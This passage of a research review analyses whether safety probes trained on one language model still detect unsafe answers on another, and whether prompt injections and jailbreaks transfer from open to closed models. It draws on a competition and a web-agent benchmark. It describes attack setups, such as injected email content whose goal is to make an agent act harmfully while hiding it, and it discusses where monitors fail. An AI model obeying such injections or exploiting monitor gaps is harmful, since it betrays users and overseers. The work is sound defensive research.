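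The safety-monitoring test used six open models and prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Each model answered the prompts, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The probe had to predict the label from the activations at the answer's tokens. The label depends on what the model does, but unlike in the sycophancy test, the model has already produced the answer when the probe judges it.

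Probes trained and tested on the same model had an AUROC of 0.949 on BeaverTails and 0.875 on Toxic-chat. Transferred probes reached 0.864 and 0.836, and retention averaged 85%. The researchers chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models, which requires labels for those models but not for the target. Losses were larger at a practical threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, transferred probes caught 64% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 53% on Toxic-chat, compared with 82% and 66% for same-model probes.

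Transfer to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was much less reliable. On BeaverTails, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.575, compared with 0.852 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself. But only three of the model's 200 test answers (1.5%) were unsafe, so the ranking of a single unsafe answer could change the AUROC by up to a third. Toxic-chat is more informative because it had about 20 unsafe answers. On that dataset, the transferred probe scored 0.669, not far below the native probe's 0.731.

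The failure on mathematics is harder to dismiss. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. Probes transferred among four other models scored 0.780, but those transferred to GPT-OSS scored 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787 on the same 500 problems, so the information was present in the model but the transferred probes couldn't read it.

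GPT-OSS was the only model in this test that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which the researchers suggest may have contributed. It also reasons before answering, so its first 128 tokens may belong to a different stage of the solution. However, probes for the correct answer to trivia questions transferred to GPT-OSS with an average AUROC of 0.944. As with steering vectors, a single similarity score for the two models could not have predicted both results.

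The direction of transfer mattered too. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved the other way scored 0.429. Model size could also matter. On multiple-choice questions, probes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probes, while transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance. This is mildly encouraging for transfer to closed models, which are usually larger than the open models a researcher would start from.

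Bakker and Louizos also tested whether similarity between models predicts probe transfer. For each pair of the six models, they measured how well the two models agreed on the distances between anchors and compared this with the AUROC of the transferred safety probes. The correlation was 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. Using retention instead of AUROC gave 0.22 on BeaverTails and −0.02 on Toxic-chat. Linear CKA wasn't a reliable predictor either. The small number of unsafe answers makes the transfer scores noisy, which would weaken any real correlation, and six models give only 15 pairs. Still, this is the closest test of the question for probes, and they found no similarity score that a developer could use to decide whether to trust a particular transfer.

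Alpman and Altun compared the two methods on their own four tasks. Their rotation with a mean-shift probe averaged 0.878, and the angle method with a logistic probe averaged 0.712. Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos took theirs from the task's own dataset, so the comparison probably understates the angle method's performance.

### A control with random weights

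Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that for probes to transfer, two models need to match only along the directions that the probes read. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and kept only the directions those probes used. They then ran unlabelled prompts through both models and used them to fit a regression that predicts a prompt's position along those directions from the target model's activations.

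As a control, they repeated the procedure with a randomly initialised network as the target. A trained map might be able to pick up toxicity from the words in a prompt, even if the target had learned nothing about language. The AUROCs for five of the probes were:

| What the probe detects | Source (Qwen-7B) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
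| Jailbreak prompts | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes performed near chance on the random network, so the map alone doesn't explain the transfer. On harmful content, however, the random network kept 45% of the source probe's above-chance performance, so part of Mistral's 94% may come from surface features of the text. The jailbreak probe, perhaps the most relevant to red-teaming, transferred well to the smaller Qwen model but poorly to Mistral.

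The control rules out a map that works on any network, but it doesn't show that Qwen and Mistral share a geometry. The prompts used to fit the map came from the same kinds of data as the probes, including toxic and harmful text. The regression could therefore learn to imitate the source's scores from whatever information Mistral had about toxicity, which is close to training a new probe with those scores as labels.

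It may also explain why regression worked here when Alpman and Altun found it inferior to rotation. If the fitting data include harmful prompts, harmfulness is no longer a low-variance direction, so the regression should shrink it less. Alpman and Altun's results fit this explanation. When they trained a regression to predict the source probe's score directly, it did 0.034 worse than the rotation on neutral sentences but matched it on unlabelled prompts from the task (0.903 and 0.902).

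Lee and Kondor report that transfer improves with both the amount and the variety of unlabelled alignment data. Removing duplicates cut their set from about 76,000 prompts to 21,000 and raised the toxicity probe's AUROC on Mistral from 0.764 to 0.812. Switching to a less redundant set of probes helped more, raising it from 0.764 to 0.924 without removing duplicates. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, up to 600 unlabelled prompts from the task gave better transfer than 20,000 neutral sentences (0.902 compared with 0.891).

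Lee and Kondor also propose measuring the share of a new probe's direction that lies within the directions already covered. A low share is a warning sign, and measuring it requires no labels. For a probe that detects privacy violations, the share was only 1.4%, and their method transferred the probe to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.68. But a regression on the full activations transferred the same probe at 0.93. The low share correctly signaled a limit of their method, but it did not mean that the two models lacked a shared concept of privacy violations.

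### Who can use a transferred probe

None of these studies used a closed model as the target, but a closed model's developer could apply any of the methods. The developer would run a few hundred unlabelled texts through both its own model and the open one to fit a rotation. The rotated probe takes almost no compute to run, although the developer still needs some safe prompts to set the threshold. It could also average probes from several open models. Alpman and Altun found that averaging across model families closed 38 to 46% of the remaining gap to a native probe on three of their four tasks.

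The benefit of transfer is often small, because native probes need few labels. A transferred mean-shift probe did about as well as a native probe trained on at most four labelled examples for the unsafe requests with safe lookalikes, 19 for other harmful requests, 21 for true and false statements, and 57 for maths difficulty. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the labelled texts are still available. Transfer is more useful when they aren't, for instance because an outside group built the probe from data it can't share. The group could give the probe to the developer, who could test it internally without sharing the closed model's activations.

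An outsider can't do any of this without the target's activations. Screening the text itself doesn't require them, and it can work just as well on some tasks. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, a classifier based on word counts and trained on all the labels scored 0.982 on jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.934 for the probe moved to Qwen-3B. For toxicity, the probe scored higher, at 0.951 compared with 0.904 for the classifier.

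Outsiders can make only the weaker claim that a similar probe would work if the developer trained one on the closed model. These results support that claim, because native probes often worked even where transferred ones failed, as with mathematical correctness on GPT-OSS.

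## Attacks carried from open to closed models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on open models could also jailbreak closed ones. A year later, Meade and colleagues found that such transfer was unreliable. Since then, people and language models have written many attacks in ordinary language, and the targets now include agents that read email, edit code and click through websites. Researchers have also run the same attacks on many open and closed models, which lets them compare transfer in both directions.

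### A competition with thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public prompt-injection competition with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Participants attacked 13 models: closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon, and open ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta. Most of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, so the pattern of transfer matters more than the exact rates. Anthropic proposed the competition and its model did best, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

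In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and the participant wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Participants could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, which is more than a real attacker would usually know.

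Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap comes from the requirement that the model's answer hide the harmful action. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer hid it in about 53% of those cases. Opus hid it in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Counting only the action, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, rather than 17 times.

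To study transfer, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on every model, including the one it had originally worked on, and on two models that had not been included earlier.

| Model the attacks first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% on a rerun | 44–81% |
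| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

No attacks transferred from Qwen3 VL, an open model, to Opus, a closed one, which is the direction that matters to a red-teamer who starts from an open model. In the other direction, at least 44% of the attacks that worked on Opus also worked on Qwen.

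The organisers published 95 of the attacks that beat Qwen, choosing ones that had not worked on any closed model. Because of this selection, "0 out of 95" does not measure the transfer rate, and tests of newer closed models that use this set will be biased too. The 0% in the table comes from the full sample of Qwen attacks, which had at most 369 (nine for each of 41 scenarios). Zero successes in a sample of 95 to 369 attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 to 3%. Even 1% could matter, because an attacker with 300 independent attacks would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

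Some closed models were much more vulnerable than others. Of the sampled attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 53% on Qwen. Only 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, so transfer rates can change a lot between versions of a product. On Opus, 2.5% worked, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those were reruns of attacks that had already worked on it, so fewer than 2% of the attacks from other models succeeded.

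Several features of the competition could exaggerate the asymmetry between Opus and the rest. Nobody beat Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so most or all of the 44 attacks on it come from the other 13, which may be easier to attack on any model. The attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro cover all 37. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which both models failed. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, so some of the attacks that beat Opus may have been developed from attacks on weaker models. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, so a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

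### Strengths and thresholds

In the competition, 0% of attacks carried over from Qwen to Opus, but at least 44% carried over from Opus to Qwen. CKA and the neighbour score give the same value in both directions, so the similarity they measure can't explain this difference, though it could still contribute to transfer.

One simple explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others and some models are harder to beat. Give each attack a strength and each model a threshold, and let an attack succeed whenever its strength reaches the threshold. Suppose participants write 1,000 attacks:

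| Strength | Number of attacks | Model A (threshold 1) | Model B (threshold 2) | Model C (threshold 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | fail | fail | fail |
| 1 | 80 | succeed | fail | fail |
| 2 | 15 | succeed | succeed | fail |
| 3 | 5 | succeed | succeed | succeed |

In total, 100 attacks beat A, 20 beat B and 5 beat C. All 5 attacks that beat C also beat A, so the transfer rate from C to A is 100%. Only 5 of the 100 attacks that beat A also beat C, so the transfer rate from A to C is 5%.

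In the competition, even the attacks that beat Opus worked on other models only 44 to 81% of the time. Chance could account for much of the shortfall, because many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had first beaten. Suppose that an attack that reaches a model's threshold works on only 60% of tries. Attacks that beat model C would then work 60% of the time, both on model A and when rerun on C, while attacks that beat A would work on C 3% of the time. These invented figures are similar to the competition's, and they don't depend on how similar the models' representations are, so A and C could have a CKA of 1 or of 0.

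Dziemian and colleagues instead suggest that the asymmetry arises because attacks on robust models exploit fundamental weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies that fail elsewhere. That may be true, but the asymmetry is weak evidence for it, because the threshold model produces the same pattern with only one kind of weakness. Their better evidence is a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Models from several developers evidently share some weakness to those attacks, but this doesn't show whether the cause is shared representations or similar training.

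Similarity adds to the explanation only if it predicts results that strengths and thresholds can't. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks beat model D, 20 beat E and 20 beat F. D and E share 15 of these attacks, but F shares only three with either of them. Three models with equal thresholds should overlap equally, so the threshold model can't explain this pattern, but similar representations in D and E might.

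Researchers could look for such cases by fitting a softer version of the model,

$$P(\text{attack } i \text{ beats model } T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-b_T)}},$$

where $a_i$ is the attack's strength and $b_T$ is the model's resistance. They could then check whether models with similar representations tend to share the successes and failures that the fit doesn't predict.

The competition results suggest that assigning each attack a single strength would not fully explain how often it succeeds across models and settings. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often when it operated a computer through screenshots (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%), while most models were more vulnerable when calling tools. The strategies that worked best on the open models also differed from those that worked best on Claude and GPT models.

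General convergence among capable models doesn't obviously explain them either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the models in the competition, capability and vulnerability were only weakly correlated (−0.31), which could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

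### The same attacks on six web agents

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 630 prompt injections on six models, which is a cleaner test than collecting separate attacks for each model. The injections combined 18 tasks on copies of popular websites with 35 templates. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5 (80, or 13%) and most often against DeepSeek-R1 (273, or 43%).

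Attacks that beat GPT-5 worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, while attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39.1% of the time. This is the same kind of asymmetry as in the competition, and here it follows from arithmetic. If $n_A$ attacks beat model A, $n_B$ beat model B and $n_{AB}$ beat both, the transfer rates are

$$T(A\to B)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A},\qquad T(B\to A)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_B}.$$

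The numerators are equal, so the rates differ only because the models fall to different numbers of attacks. The published rates are enough to work out the counts for GPT-5 and each of the other models:

| Other model | Attacks that beat it | Shared with GPT-5 | Expected by chance | GPT-5 to other | Other to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (closed) | 128 | 72 | 16 | 90% | 56% |
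| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 192 | 63 | 24 | 79% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 273 | 71 | 35 | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 171 | 65 | 22 | 81% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 104 | 59 | 13 | 74% | 57% |

The 26% transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 is close to the maximum possible, 29%, because only 80 attacks beat GPT-5 while 273 beat DeepSeek-R1. The transfer rate from an open model to a closed one can therefore be low even when almost all the attacks that beat the closed model also beat the open one.

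The number of attacks that work on both models is the same whichever model they are transferred from, so a symmetric similarity score might predict it. Predicting the transfer rate in each direction would also require knowing how many attacks work on each model.

The overlaps are well above what we would expect if the models failed independently (the "expected by chance" column, $n_An_B/630$). If thresholds were strict, all 80 attacks that beat GPT-5 would work on every other model, but only 74 to 90% worked on each. In each of the 15 pairs of models, 67 to 90% of the attacks that worked on the model with fewer successful attacks also worked on the other. Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, so chance may account for part of the shortfall.

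GPT-5 shares more successful attacks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 than with GPT-OSS-120B, even though OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and more attacks succeed against GPT-OSS-120B than against Claude.

Much of the overlap may come from the design of the web pages. Attacks that used buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 113 of the 128 on Claude. If half of all the attacks used buttons, their higher success rate alone would raise the expected overlap between the two models from 16 attacks to about 28. In a separate test on one site, success varied more than tenfold with the position of the injected text.

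A model's threshold can likewise reflect its capability as well as its safety training. Only 104 attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, but it completed only 22% of its tasks without an attack. Some injections may have failed because the agent couldn't use the website well enough to follow them.

### Open-model attacks that reached closed models

Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks from an open Qwen model succeeded on average 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of 40 jailbreaks from the open gpt-oss-120B worked when replayed on GPT-5.

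The same 40 jailbreaks also worked 70% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that the shared developer doesn't fully explain the second result. They worked only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed only the attacks with the highest harm score on the source model, so the 70% is a rate for selected attacks. The source model, gpt-oss-120B, was also the study's main judge, so a check with a different judge would be useful.

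In both studies, Claude models resisted transferred attacks better than the other closed models, as expected if models have different thresholds. But one of Wu and colleagues' results doesn't fit the idea that an attack has a single strength. They produced two sets of attacks, and the set that generally did better on the models it was optimised against did worse on every model it was transferred to. An attack can apparently do well on its source model by exploiting that model's quirks, much as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected for image jailbreaks.

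### Filters outside the model

The filters around a closed model also lower measured transfer. If they let through a share $f$ of attacks that would otherwise reach the user, and the model complies with a share $m$ of those, the observed success rate is

$$\text{success rate}=f\times m.$$

Suppose a set of attacks would work 40% of the time on both an open and a closed model without filters, but the closed model has filters that block three-quarters of the successful attacks. An outsider would measure success rates of 40% and 10%, and might wrongly conclude that the models themselves respond differently.

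The competition's organisers asked vendors to switch off any such filters, so their results mostly compare the models themselves. The same attacks might have worked less often on the finished products. Wu and colleagues list filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons why their attacks worked less often on closed models, but their experiments don't separate them.

A failed attack on a closed product is weak evidence that its model represents the input differently from the model the attack was developed on, because the product's filters may have blocked the attack. A successful attack is more informative about the product's security, since it got past both the filters and the model.

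### Who can measure similarity on a closed model

None of these studies measured how similar the closed targets were to the models the attacks came from. Computing CKA or the neighbour score requires activations from both models in a pair, and outsiders don't have them for closed models. In the competition, an outsider could compute these scores for only the six pairs among the four open models, out of 78 pairs among all 13 models. In the web-agent benchmark, an outsider could compute them for three of the 15 pairs. Outsiders therefore can't check whether similarity explains any of the overlap between an open model and a closed one.

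A closed model's developer could make this comparison, and developers already study their closed models' activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into text, which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The publicly released trained versions are for open models.

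Two companies could also compare their closed models without exchanging parameters. For the neighbour score, each could run the same public prompts and share only a list of each prompt's nearest neighbours. CKA would require sharing the full table of dot products between the prompts' activations. This reveals more, because anyone with the table can reconstruct the centred activations for those prompts, up to a rotation.

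Outside evaluators working inside the companies might also be able to make the comparison, but only one of the arrangements announced in late 2026 clearly involves model internals. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to "analyze model internals", which almost certainly means reading activations. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

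OpenAI says METR's first assessment includes sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and covers transcripts and monitoring records from that run. Apollo Research will have access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, and tools for its own tests. OpenAI doesn't mention activations in either case. Checkpoint access could include them, but only if evaluators can inspect the model as it runs and not just collect its answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which would not necessarily require activations.

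Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The access sounds broader than the arrangements at OpenAI, but the announcement doesn't confirm that the team can read activations.

Evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A single similarity score between a closed model and an open one would probably help competitors little, so evaluators might find it easier to publish.
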